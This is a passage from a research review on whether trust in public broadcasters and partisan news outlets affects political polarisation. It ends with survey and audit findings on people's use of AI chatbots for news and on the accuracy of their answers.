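Among people who watched equally often, those who trusted public broadcasters more perceived less threat (−0.099). The regression controlled for left-right position, age and education, but not for how trusting people are in general. The association may therefore not be a direct effect of trust in broadcasters, because people who expect the best of strangers might trust both refugees and newsreaders.

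In the model that runs from use to trust, people who watched more public television trusted it more, and those who trusted it more perceived less threat. This decrease in perceived threat through trust (0.028) almost exactly offset the small increase associated with watching itself, leaving a total of −0.005. A survey that recorded only viewing would therefore have found almost no link between viewing and perceived threat.

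De Coninck and colleagues then tested whether the link between viewing and perceived threat depended on trust. Among people with high trust in public television, perceived threat was much the same however often they watched, but among people with low trust, it was higher in those who watched more. Trust does seem to matter, but not in the way we would expect if viewing benefited people who trust the broadcaster and left sceptics unchanged.

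The distrustful viewers may have thought the broadcaster was wrong more often than right, and so taken its reports as evidence for the opposite. De Coninck and colleagues suggest that some people watch from habit and respond only selectively to what they hear. People who already feared refugees may also have watched more news about them and disliked the coverage. One survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

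Pooling the seven countries is also a problem because Hungary often departed from the general pattern. De Coninck and colleagues relate this to the Hungarian government's hard line on migration and its restrictions on the media. Where a public channel repeats the government's warnings about refugees, the people who trust it may be the most worried.

Preliminary results by the researcher Jihye Park bear more directly on polarisation. In *Does Cross-Cutting Media Exposure Reduce Polarisation?* (2023), the media scholar Axel Bruns summarises her conference talk on a 2022 survey of party supporters in the United States and South Korea. People with high trust in the media used more mainstream news and more news from outlets aligned with the other party. Those who used these opposing outlets were less hostile to the other party, but using mainstream news made no apparent difference.

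If these results hold up, they support the claim that trust works by changing what people watch. But they count against the assumption that a neutral source for everybody reduces polarisation, since mainstream news is the nearest thing in the survey to a public broadcaster's bulletin. The results could also arise because people who don't much dislike the other party are more willing to read its newspapers. One experiment avoided this problem by having Fox News viewers watch CNN.

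### Who trusts the broadcaster

A broadcaster's average trust score can hide large differences between political camps. *Examining trust in public service news providers* (Pickering and Sunahara, 2025) compared the BBC with NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. In monthly surveys from December 2022 to June 2024, 11,170 respondents in England and 28,660 in Japan rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| | England | Japan |
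|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the public broadcaster | 3.55 (BBC) | 3.11 (NHK) |
| Average trust in newspapers and television in general | 3.52 | 3.79 |
| Average trust in news on social media | 2.44 | 3.40 |
| Change in trust in the public broadcaster for each step to the right on an 11-point political scale | −0.125 | −0.049 |

The BBC scored higher than NHK on average, but trust in it was much more partisan. Among otherwise similar people, Liberal Democrat voters trusted the BBC about 1.2 points more than Conservative voters did, and Labour voters about 0.7 points more. In Japan, supporters of the Constitutional Democratic Party, the main centre-left opposition, trusted NHK only about 0.4 points more than supporters of the governing Liberal Democratic Party, which is conservative. Supporters of small fringe parties trusted NHK least.

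The regression also controls for trust in the government. Each extra point of trust in the government was associated with 0.4 points more trust in the BBC. The Conservatives were in power throughout, and their voters presumably trusted the government more than other voters did, so the gap in trust in the BBC between the parties' voters would probably be smaller without this control.

Pickering and Sunahara think the way each country governs its broadcaster explains some of the difference. The BBC has more editorial independence than NHK, and Conservative politicians have often attacked it. The Japanese parliament approves NHK's budget, and NHK tends to avoid controversial subjects. This avoidance may protect it from partisan anger, but it also gives NHK a reputation for being dull. A comparison of only two countries cannot separate the effect of governance from the other differences between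 England and Japan. The surveys also had no questions about what people watched.

Polarisation may depend more on how evenly people across the political spectrum trust a broadcaster than on their average trust, since a report can divide people when only some of them believe it. NHK is trusted less than the BBC but more evenly, so it could do more to narrow disagreements over facts, though nobody has tested this.

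The Czech Republic fits less well with the idea that reliable reporting earns trust on all sides. Macková, Smejkal and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and Political Attitudes of Public Service Media Audiences*, studied Czech Television, which more than half of the population trusts. They cite an analysis that judged 97.7% of its news stories balanced and found only minor faults in the rest. Even so, trust in the broadcaster followed the country's divide between liberals and conservatives.

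Macková and colleagues first drew on 27 interviews that a trained interviewer carried out in 2018. Those who trusted the channel and those who did not largely agreed that it represented a liberal, pro-European outlook. People who shared that outlook called the channel objective, while others called it hostile. A 62-year-old man complained that a presenter would invite politicians from two right-wing parties and a single Communist, who barely got to speak. Some of the trust was little more than habit, as several people said they trusted the channel because it had always been there.

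The researchers then analysed a survey of 3,251 people from the winter of 2019–20. They sorted respondents by whether they named Czech Television among their most important sources (45.5%), named it among the outlets it is good to avoid (9.6%) or did neither (44.9%). A more favourable attitude to the European Union roughly halved the odds of being an avoider rather than a regular viewer, as did more trust in journalists. Avoiders were also more interested in politics than regular viewers, so indifference does not explain their avoidance.

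Macková and colleagues distinguish normative trust, the expectation that journalists will keep to professional standards, from cohesive trust, the expectation that the media will represent people like oneself. Careful reporting can earn a broadcaster normative trust without cohesive trust, because no newsroom can make every group feel represented. If answers to a trust question mostly reflect cohesive trust, they partly measure political agreement with the broadcaster. Trust might then be associated with lower polarisation because the less hostile camp happens to share the broadcaster's outlook.

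The Reuters Institute's *Do people think public service news is good for their country?* (2026) covers 26 countries. On average, 37% of respondents thought that news from public broadcasters had a positive effect on life in their country, 22% thought it had a negative effect, and most of the rest were in between. The positive share minus the negative share ranged from +48 points in Norway to −23 in Serbia.

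In the United Kingdom, opinion was almost evenly split overall, but the balance was +18 among people on the left and −36 among people on the right. The gap between left and right was even larger in the United States. In Finland, the balance was also higher on the left (+63) than on the right (+18), but both were positive. The left and right can therefore differ in how much they trust a broadcaster without either side rejecting it.

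The left is sometimes the more hostile side. In Italy, the balance on the left was −20, much lower than on the right, after leadership changes at the public broadcaster Rai that many people saw as tightening political control. Across all 26 countries, the most common complaint by far was political or other outside influence, which 71% of critics mentioned. People seem to judge a broadcaster partly by who they think controls it, and a change of government can reverse which side is more critical.

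In the United Kingdom, 39% of people who used BBC news thought that public service news had a positive effect on society, compared with 14% of people who did not use it. Most of the BBC's own audience therefore did not give a positive answer. The Reuters Institute points out that trust in these broadcasters is often considerably higher than approval of their effect, but the result is still a reason not to assume that viewers are supporters.

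### How polarisation can lower trust

All of these associations could also arise because polarisation comes first. Someone who despises the other side may stop watching a channel that treats that side with respect. Ofcom surveyed people only once, so it can't rule out this reverse causation.

Very little selective avoidance would be enough to produce Ofcom's result, even if the news had no effect on anyone. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 people find it hard to be friends across the Brexit divide, and that 18% of them avoid public broadcasters, compared with 14% of the other 760. About 43 avoiders would then find such friendships hard and 106 would not, so the share who find them hard would be about 29% among avoiders and 23% among everyone else. These are almost exactly the percentages that Ofcom reported.

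Polarisation may also change how people see the news they watch. Strong partisans on both sides watch the same coverage and each conclude that it is biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Suiter and Fletcher, in *Polarization and partisanship*, looked for consequences of this effect in 2017 survey data from 57,527 people in 35 countries. They scored partisanship from 0 to 3, based on distance from the centre of a seven-point left-right scale, and measured trust on five-point scales.

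Partisans trusted news in general only slightly less, and the news they used themselves only slightly more. People at either political extreme had about 0.09 points less trust in news overall than people at the centre. By comparison, trust was 0.23 points higher for each step up in how free from political influence people thought the media were. The gap between partisans' trust in their own news and in news generally was much clearer in the United States and Hungary than elsewhere.

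Suiter and Fletcher found no sign that people in more polarised countries trusted the news less. They measured national polarisation by the effective number of parties, assuming that fewer parties mean more polarisation. They concede that this is a poor substitute, since a country with many parties can still be bitterly divided, so the result is weak evidence against an effect of national polarisation. Their measure of partisanship has a similar limit, because a person can hold far-left or far-right views without disliking anyone.

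American surveys show how far trust can divide along party lines. In a Pew Research Center survey about 30 news sources, reported in Bauder's *Study finds little agreement between Republicans and Democrats on media sources*, only Forbes and The Wall Street Journal were more trusted than distrusted by sympathisers of both parties. In YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), trust fell for most of the 48 outlets in the survey, while their ranking changed little. Findings from the United States may not apply to countries where a public broadcaster has a large audience among supporters of every party, and findings from those countries may not apply to the United States.

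*Mass polarization reduces political trust* (Kelly, 2025) provides the best evidence that polarisation can reduce trust, though it covers only trust in politicians, parties and parliaments. Kelly suggests that people who see their fellow citizens turn vicious over politics blame the political system, even if they take no side themselves.

He first combined surveys conducted in 42 countries between 1996 and 2020. Where affective polarisation (dislike of opposing parties and their supporters) was one standard deviation higher, political trust was about 0.12 standard deviations lower, after accounting for the economy, corruption and other national conditions. Ideological polarisation (disagreement over policy) had no clear association with trust.

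Within countries, however, more polarised people had slightly more political trust, and living in a polarised society went with lower trust mainly among the least polarised. A correlation between countries can therefore run in the opposite direction to the correlation between individuals, which is a good reason not to use the EBU's national correlations as evidence of how trust affects individuals.

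In March 2025, Kelly also ran an experiment with 2,257 people in the United Kingdom. Some read a short newspaper-style article arguing that the public is less polarised than most people think, while control groups read articles that did not mention polarisation. The version that covered both dislike and disagreement over policy raised political trust by 0.14 standard deviations. Versions that covered only one of these had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant in the full sample. When Kelly excluded a small number of people who had misread the article's tone, the effect of the version about dislike became significant.

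The experiment changed what people believed about polarisation, not how polarised they were, and it measured trust immediately afterwards. Pickering and Sunahara's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on trust in the BBC, if we assume that trust in the government influences it. An increase of 0.14 standard deviations in trust in the government would be about 0.2 points on their seven-point scale, and people with 0.2 points more trust in the government trusted the BBC about 0.08 points more, which would be a small effect. Years of growing hostility might have a much larger effect than one article did, but no survey here follows the same people for long enough to find out.

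The two directions of causation can reinforce each other. If hostile people leave the broadcaster's audience and then hear less from the other side, a small initial difference in hostility between viewers and non-viewers could grow. A single survey would show an association between viewing and goodwill, but not how much of it came from hostile people leaving and how much from watching the news.

### Which claim about trust the surveys support

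The claim that trust reduces polarisation by getting people to use a source has the most support, but the evidence that trust increases use is stronger than the evidence that use lowers polarisation. De Coninck and colleagues found a strong association between trusting public television and watching it. The French panel study, *Re-assessing the Dynamics of News Use and Trust*, found that a person's trust in an outlet tends to rise before their use of it does. The evidence that use lowers polarisation comes mainly from Ofcom's friendship questions and Park's preliminary results, and selective avoidance could explain both. Park's results also suggest that the exposure that helps is to news from the other side, which people can find without a public broadcaster.

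The claim that trust moderates the effect of viewing has less support. Only De Coninck and colleagues tested it for public television. They found an interaction between trust and viewing, but the outcome was fear of refugees rather than polarisation, and trusting viewers who watched more were no less fearful. The claim that trust lowers polarisation by itself has the least support. The nearest evidence is that, among people who watch equally often, those with more trust perceive less threat, but a trusting temperament or agreement with the broadcaster's outlook could also explain this.

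Even if the Ofcom survey had asked about trust, it would have been too imprecise to test reliably whether the effect of viewing depends on trust. Ofcom's estimate for relative dislike over Brexit has a margin of error of more than 5 points either way. A test of whether the effect depends on trust would be at best half as precise, so the effect would have to differ by about 11 points between trusting and distrustful people to be statistically significant. In practice the test would be even less precise, because it needs people who trust public broadcasters but never use them, and there are probably few such people.

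A better survey would have several times as many participants and ask them repeatedly over several years about their trust in the broadcaster, their use of it and their feelings towards the other side. If trust and use rose before dislike of the other side fell, reverse causation would be a much less likely explanation. An election or a political scandal could still change all three at once, so this survey would not replace an experiment.

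## Experiments that change people's news source or what they know about it

An experiment assigns the source at random, which avoids the problem of people choosing their own news. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the source caused the difference.

Most of these experiments, however, randomly assign what people watch or read, not whether they believe it. Someone paid to watch a channel may still think its reports are false. In ordinary life too, researchers consistently find only a modest correlation between trusting news media and using them, as *Exploring Possible Explanations for the Modest Relationship Between News Media Trust* (2026) notes. Experiments on exposure therefore measure how a source affects people given the trust they already have in it. To measure the effect of trust itself, researchers have to change people's opinion of a source at random, which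 few have tried.

The field experiments below all used outlets that lean to one side, not public broadcasters, so they are better tests of exposure to opposing views than of a shared, impartial source.

### Three experiments that changed people's news

In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN. The 763 participants watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, according to Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*. Broockman and Kalla randomly chose about 40% of them and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings for four weeks, if they could answer quiz questions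 about the programmes. Those offered the money watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, ran a much longer experiment in Türkiye. The Justice and Development Party (AKP) has governed the country since 2002, and pro-government outlets make up about 90% of the national media. The researchers recruited people through Facebook advertisements in 2021 and asked how they felt about the AKP. They then randomly assigned some of its supporters to one of two anti-government outlets, Gazete Duvar or Medyascope, and some of its opponents to one of two pro-government outlets, Hürriyet or Sabah. These participants were to follow their outlet on social media for seven months. They also received three of its headlines a week through an app and could earn rewards in monthly quizzes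 about its stories. The main comparison covers 3,171 people, including a control group that was assigned no outlet, and 2,209 of them answered the final survey.

*The consequences of online partisan media* (2021), by Andrew Guess and three colleagues, describes a gentler experiment on 1,037 American internet users during the 2018 midterm election campaign. The researchers asked a third of the participants to make Fox News their browser's homepage for a month and another third to use HuffPost, a left-leaning site. The rest changed nothing. Software on the participants' devices recorded about 19 million web visits, so the researchers did not have to rely on people's memories of what they had read.

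The experiments gave people very different amounts of exposure. In the first week, the new homepage added about two minutes a day on the Fox site or 50 seconds a day on HuffPost, according to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust*. That is about 14 minutes a week for Fox or 6 for HuffPost, compared with almost 350 minutes of CNN for the Fox viewers who were paid to watch it. If the homepages changed few opinions, that would be weak evidence about the effect of watching a channel for hours.

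### Effects on political views

Three days after the payments stopped, the Fox viewers who had watched CNN were less likely than the others to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, or that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot more police officers if Joe Biden won. They were also more likely to support voting by post. They rated Donald Trump about 3 points lower on a feeling thermometer, but Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted. Lempinen reports that their attitudes to policing, race and climate change were largely unchanged.

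Broockman and Kalla attribute this pattern to "partisan coverage filtering", in which a network leaves out facts that would embarrass its own side. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Fox reported almost nothing about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than in other countries. CNN gave little coverage to the agreements that Trump's government had helped broker between Israel and Arab states. A Fox viewer who switched could therefore learn new facts without first having to accept a liberal argument. The final version of the study, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, also emphasises learning. According to the summary in PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, attitudes became more moderate on the topics the networks covered.

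The participants who watched CNN also watched less Fox, which may explain some of the effect. Two months later, most of them had gone back to Fox and to their earlier opinions.

In Türkiye, both groups moved towards the other side over the seven months. The table compares each group with similar people who had no outlet to follow. "Weak evidence" means a result is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

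| After seven months | Government supporters who received anti-government news | Government opponents who received pro-government news |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for the AKP (1 to 5) | −0.14 (weak evidence) | +0.19 |
| Intention to vote for the AKP or its ally | −6 percentage points (weak evidence) | +5 percentage points |
| Liking for opposition parties (1 to 5) | +0.18 | No change |
| Intention to vote for the opposition | No change | −6 percentage points (weak evidence) |
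| Trust in the other side's outlets, relative to their own side's | +0.25 standard deviations | +0.15 standard deviations |

These averages include people who ignored the outlet, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger. The effects of the pro-government outlets also lasted longer. More than a year after the rewards stopped, the opponents who had received them still liked the AKP 0.20 points more and were 5 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for it. Most of the effects of the anti-government outlets had faded by then.

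Bowles and colleagues think the pro-government outlets persuaded people partly by covering more subjects. Of the pro-government outlets' articles, 26% dealt with one of eight contentious issues, such as corruption or inflation, compared with 42% of the anti-government outlets' articles. Participants who received the pro-government outlets later rated them as more varied and entertaining. A broadcaster that mixes politics with sport and weather might keep a politically divided audience in the same way, although the experiment did not vary the mix of subjects.

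The Turkish results also show why less polarisation is not always an improvement. Among less committed opponents of the government, those who received pro-government news ended with 0.15 standard deviations less support for democratic principles. People had moved closer together partly by accepting the outlook of media that the government influences.

After adjusting for the number of outcomes they tested in the homepage experiment, Guess and his colleagues found little evidence that either site changed participants' opinions or feelings. The one exception, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, was that HuffPost users became more liberal on immigration over time. But participants in both groups were better than the control group at telling real recent events from invented ones.

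### Effects on dislike of the other side

People can change their minds about postal voting without thinking any better of the other party's voters. According to Bowles and colleagues, the month of CNN did not reduce affective polarisation. The Fox viewers became slightly less favourable towards Trump, but their trust in Biden did not rise.

In Türkiye, the researchers measured affective polarisation by asking people whether they trusted supporters of each side and would accept them as neighbours or friends. After four months, it was lower in every group that had received the other side's news. By seven months, this effect had disappeared, even though participants were still using the outlets. Bowles and colleagues suggest that a lasting improvement may require people to meet their opponents as well as read their news.

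Their conclusion depends on how they measure affective polarisation. They count liking for a party as part of ideological polarisation, whereas American researchers, who use a feeling thermometer, count it as affective. Government supporters who received anti-government news liked the AKP 0.14 points less and the opposition 0.18 points more on a five-point scale, which narrowed the gap between the two ratings by about 0.32 points. By the American measure, these supporters became less affectively polarised, although by the end they felt no warmer towards the opposition's voters.

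Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Bowles and colleagues cite one by Levy (2021) in which people followed outlets from the other side on Facebook for two months. Their affective polarisation fell but their political opinions did not change, the reverse of the result in Türkiye. In another, by Bail and colleagues (2018), seeing posts from the other side on Twitter for a month made Republicans more polarised but had no effect on Democrats. Partisan news from one's own side may be more consistently harmful. It increased affective polarisation in experiments summarised by the Polarization Research Lab.

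### Effects on trust in the media

If greater trust were the reason hostility or disagreement fell in these experiments, trust should have risen in each of them. It rose in Türkiye as political disagreement fell, but it did not rise in the CNN experiment.

The Fox viewers changed their beliefs without coming to trust CNN, and their opinion of it did not improve even after a month. Their opinion of Fox fell, and they became more likely, by 0.20 standard deviations, to disagree that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. If these viewers had really thought that CNN was right only half the time, then by Bayes' rule its reports should not have changed their beliefs. Perhaps they trusted it more on particular facts than they were willing to tell a pollster. Television also shows some evidence directly, and a viewer needs little trust in CNN to notice that few people at a rally are wearing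 masks.

This result counts against Nguyen's account of echo chambers, which implies that exposure should do nothing, or backfire, among people who have learned to distrust a source. These viewers had heard Trump attack CNN's credibility for years, and Broockman and Kalla had thought it quite possible that they would resist everything CNN told them. However, the lottery included only people willing to watch CNN for money, so it excluded anyone who despised the channel too much to watch it at any price.

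In Türkiye, trust in the other side's outlets had risen in both groups by the end of the seven months, and the increase was about the same size more than a year after the rewards stopped. But dislike of the other side's supporters had returned to its usual level by the end of the seven months, so higher trust in the other side's news was evidently not enough to keep hostility down.

The homepage experiment instead lowered trust in the mainstream press in both the Fox and the HuffPost groups. Guess and his colleagues could still detect the fall almost a year later, even though the experiment had added only a few minutes of reading a week. JungHwan Yang, one of the researchers, argues that lower trust can promote polarisation by making people less receptive to information that challenges them. That may be true over a longer period, but the researchers found no major change in how participants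 felt about the parties. The loss of trust may have been too small to have a detectable effect on those feelings.

In Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media*, Guess suggests that public media and online platforms could use similar defaults to promote authoritative, non-partisan news. The same method would be a good test of the broadcaster finding. Researchers could set the BBC's news site as the homepage for a random half of a large British sample, then track people's trust in the BBC and their feelings about the other political side for a year.

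### Whether prior trust changed the effect

Nearly everyone in the CNN experiment began with a low opinion of the channel, so the result shows that exposure can work despite distrust, but not whether it would have worked better on people who trusted CNN. In the homepage experiment, the main finding is about trust as an outcome.

The Turkish experiment comes closest. Bowles and colleagues measured trust in the media at the start, but their main analysis compares strong partisans with weak ones. Partisanship is a reasonable substitute for trust in pro-government outlets, because strong opponents of the government initially trusted those outlets about half a standard deviation less than the average participant, and strong supporters about half a standard deviation more. It is a worse substitute for trust in anti-government outlets, which many participants did not know.

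Pro-government news raised liking for the AKP by 0.26 points among weak opponents of the government and by only 0.06 among strong ones. We would expect this if distrust weakened the effect, but the difference of 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.27, so it could easily be due to chance. Strong partisans also tended to read less of the other side's news. When the researchers made a rough adjustment for this, the effect on people who did read it looked similar for strong and weak partisans. Distrust may therefore limit changes in opinion mainly by making people read less. This fits the claim that trust affects how much people use a source better than the claim that trust changes the effect of using it.

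After four months of pro-government news, strong opponents of the government liked the AKP less than similar people in the control group did, but this backlash had disappeared by seven months. If the experiment had ended at four months, it might have seemed that news from a distrusted source backfires.

### Changing a source's reputation

In *When Do Sources Persuade?*, Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022) manipulated people's trust in a news outlet. Because a real outlet's reputation is hard to separate from its politics and familiarity, they invented an outlet called 24hr Nation and varied what people heard about it. In October 2020, 2,497 Americans saw its name and logo. Some were also told that it had won an award for independent journalism, and others that it had won an "Ignoble Press Award". About a week later, those who returned saw a fictional rating service's report that the outlet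 either met all nine of the service's standards of credibility and transparency or severely violated basic ones, depending on their group.

These few lines of text had a substantial effect on trust. The bad reputation lowered it by 0.55 points on a five-point scale compared with no information, and the good one raised it. About six days later, the effects were roughly half as large. People who read good things about 24hr Nation also rated *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today* slightly worse. The researchers propose that people may have a limited amount of trust to divide among news outlets, but they call the evidence only suggestive. If so, a campaign to raise trust in one source could lower trust in others.

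The participants then read opinion articles under the outlet's name. Their responses to an article supporting gun rights show how trust can affect persuasion. The article moved opinion 0.34 points towards gun rights among people who had heard that the outlet was credible, but it backfired slightly among those who had heard nothing about the outlet, moving their opinion 0.22 points towards gun control. The difference between the two effects is 0.56 points.

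An article in favour of protecting American industry from foreign competition had effects of −0.18 and +0.38, which also differ by 0.56. On these two topics, the outlet's reputation seems to have determined whether its arguments persuaded readers.

Other results from the same experiment fit this explanation less well. The interaction for gun rights was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. A bad reputation also appeared to make the protectionist article more persuasive, which trust can't explain. Reputation made no detectable difference for an article on a less partisan subject, subsidising shorter working hours during the pandemic. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess conclude that reputation strongly affected trust but had an inconsistent effect on persuasion.

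The experiment did not measure dislike of the other party, so it can't settle whether trust reduces affective polarisation. It suggests that the answer depends on what the trusted source publishes. A good reputation made two articles with a Republican slant more persuasive. If the readers persuaded by the articles were already Republicans, more trust would have widened the gap between the parties.

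Republicans and conservatives responded more to praise for the unknown outlet, while Democrats and liberals responded more to criticism of it. People who already trusted the media in general were also more affected by criticism and less affected by praise. A seemingly neutral rating can therefore change trust by different amounts on the left and the right.

Two other experiments tried to raise trust in real news organisations by defending them. In *Checking facts and fighting back*, participants used an online news portal for a week. Fact checks raised their trust in mainstream media only when the portal also carried opinion pieces defending journalism. The effects were small and about the same for Republicans and Democrats.

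*Restoring trust in truth-seekers* reports that opinion pieces defending the impartiality of journalists and the justice system raised trust in mainstream news. They also improved Republicans' evaluations of news stories about Trump and Russia by about 0.36 points, with no clear change among Democrats. This left the two parties' evaluations about 0.2 points apart, compared with 0.5 and 0.7 points in the two control groups. The result is some of the better evidence that trying to raise trust can narrow a partisan divide. But the opinion pieces may have changed evaluations of the stories directly, rather than by raising trust, and the divide was over news stories, not feelings about the other party's supporters.

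### When the message determines the trust

All these experiments treat trust as something people have before they see a message, but *The Fake News Effect* shows how the message can create trust. In the models by Hahn and Gentzkow and their colleagues, people come to trust a source that agrees with them because they take agreement as evidence of reliability. This experiment removed that reason and tested whether people still put more trust in sources that agreed with them.

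One of its questions gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. Someone who answered 50 might then see a message that the true rate was higher. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and the participant had to estimate the chance that it came from True News.

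By the participant's own estimate, there is a 50% chance that the truth is above 50, in which case True News would send this message. There is also a 50% chance that it is below 50, in which case Fake News would send it. Bayes' rule then gives:

posterior odds of True News = prior odds × 0.5 / 0.5 = prior odds

The message therefore contains no information about its source, whether it says the answer is higher or lower. If participants trust one message more than the other, the reason must be something else, such as which one they would prefer to be true.

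On political questions, participants gave an average chance of about 62% that a message came from True News when it favoured their party, and about 53% when it did not. The odds they gave that a message was honest were therefore about 1.45 times as high when it favoured their party. The difference appeared on eight of the nine political topics, and again in a new sample a year later. Among the strongest partisans, it was about 14 percentage points.

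Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News on these questions, by about 6 percentage points. People's guesses tend to be wrong in the direction that suits their party, and because Fake News messages are always false, they tell these people that the true answer is even further in that direction. A Republican who has overestimated the murder rate, for example, is told that it was even higher. Messages that moved people away from the average guess also had more influence than those that moved them towards it, so beliefs grew further apart even though nobody had received any real information.

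The sources in this experiment had no history, whereas a broadcaster has a reputation that one unwelcome story may not damage.

### The same words under a different logo

Partisans might also reject a report simply because of who published it. Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media*, tested this in July 2017 with 3,932 responses from an online panel. Participants read a short article about the health care bills then before Congress. It carried a CNN header, a Fox News header or no header. The last sentence correctly stated in half the versions that young adults could stay on their parents' insurance until they were 26, and falsely stated in the other half that they would lose this cover at 18. Participants then rated the accuracy of the false claim from 1 to 4.

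Reading the false version had by far the largest effect, and people in both parties tended to believe it. The logo made little difference. Democrats were somewhat less likely (by 0.20 points) to believe the false claim when it came from Fox, but the researchers could not rule out that Republicans reacted the same way. Republicans were not significantly more sceptical when it came from CNN.

A survey by the polling company Morning Consult seems to contradict this. It also showed people identical headlines under CNN, Fox or neutral branding. The shares of Democrats and Republicans who thought a headline would be accurate differed by up to 35 percentage points under the Fox logo and up to 28 points under the CNN logo.

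The choice of subject probably explains much of the difference. Clayton and colleagues chose a detail that both parties' supporters liked and that gave no hint of political slant. The Morning Consult headlines covered subjects such as climate change and Trump's order to stop separating immigrant families, which people could have disagreed about regardless of the logo. Some of Clayton's participants may also have simply repeated what they had just read. The two studies suggest that distrust of an outlet matters less when it reports uncontroversial facts, such as insurance rules, than when it covers politically charged subjects, such as elections.

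### Whether transparency raises trust

A newsroom that people distrust because they suspect it of political bias could try publishing its journalists' politics. *In Diversity We Trust?* (DuBosar, Hmielowski and Rasul, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this. Participants read a short description of a news outlet, and most also saw a graphic of its journalists' political views. *A newsroom's political makeup affects public trust, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes the results.

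In the first experiment, the graphic described the newsroom of a real programme, *The National Desk*, as either balanced, with a large liberal majority or with a large conservative majority. A control group saw no graphic. Democrats and Republicans both trusted the programme much less when most of its journalists were from the other side, but neither group trusted it more when most were from their own. People who were shown a balanced newsroom trusted the programme about as much as the control group did.

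The second experiment used party membership instead of ideology and added a newsroom of mostly independents, which did about as well as the balanced one. The third repeated this with a fictional outlet, in case opinions of the real programme had affected the answers, and the results were similar. In all three, people who trusted the outlet less were less inclined to use it and more inclined to avoid it.

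This kind of disclosure therefore harms a newsroom that leans to one side and has no clear benefit for one that doesn't. It could also make trust more partisan. Suppose both parties' supporters rate an outlet at 3 out of 5, and it then reveals that most of its journalists are Democrats. Republicans might lower their rating to 2 while Democrats stayed at 3, creating a partisan gap. Participants in the experiments did not read any articles, and the experiments did not measure polarisation, so they cannot show whether such a gap would make people more hostile to each other.

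Lower trust would not necessarily be better calibrated either. A journalist's party is at most indirect evidence of how accurate their reports are, and participants had no other evidence. An outlet's record of errors and corrections would be more relevant.

The rating of 24hr Nation was more effective than the staff graphic. It resembled the ratings that NewsGuard gives news sites through its browser plug-in. Readers have to draw their own conclusion from a breakdown of the staff, which they don't have to do with a rating, and they may give any sign of the other side more weight than evidence of balance. The rating service and the outlet were both invented. Participants trusted 24hr Nation more because a body they had never heard of called it transparent, even though they had seen nothing of how the outlet worked.

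## How far people trust AI assistants for news, and how accurate the answers are

AI assistants have a record that people can check, unlike the fictional outlet 24hr Nation. Researchers have asked them many thousands of questions about news and elections and graded the answers. Separately, pollsters have asked people how much they trust what assistants tell them.

### Who uses AI assistants for news, and who trusts them

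The broadest survey is the Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report*, whose 2026 edition covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. Most of the growth in weekly use came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, notes that use for news is not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States.

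People at the political extremes use chatbots for news more than average, at 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. The Reuters Institute attributes this to their greater interest in news. Use is nearly equal on the two sides, unlike trust in the BBC, which is lopsided, but the two sides could still differ in how far they believe the chatbots' answers.

Across all markets, 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among people who use chatbots for news and 17% among those who don't. About 10% of people use chatbots for news, so these figures imply that people who trust them are about three times as likely to use them as people who don't trust them (22% against 7%). The Reuters Institute also found that trust and use are more closely linked for chatbots than for social media, perhaps because people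 have to choose to ask a chatbot but often come across news on social media by accident. As with broadcasters, people may come to trust chatbots before or after they start using them.

About a third of users ask chatbots how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low.

Americans seem warier. *State of the Facts 2026* (Torres, 2026) reports that in a poll of 1,036 adults in July and August, only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, while 49% were not very or not at all confident. 20% thought such information was easy to verify. Even so, AP-NORC (2026), the polling centre that ran the survey, reports that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% in 2024 to 11%, and use of AI-powered search results from 7% to 15%.

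Estimates of how many Americans use AI for politics vary widely with the question asked. The newsletter anchorchange reports a poll in which 9% of voters said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or to help them decide as a voter. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites another survey, in which 40% of respondents had used AI to look up election information. People may not think of looking up a polling place as learning about politics, and many read an AI summary above their search results without thinking of it as using AI.

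### Accuracy on the news

The most widely quoted audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the EBU produced with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. Almost half the answers had at least one significant issue. A third had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information.

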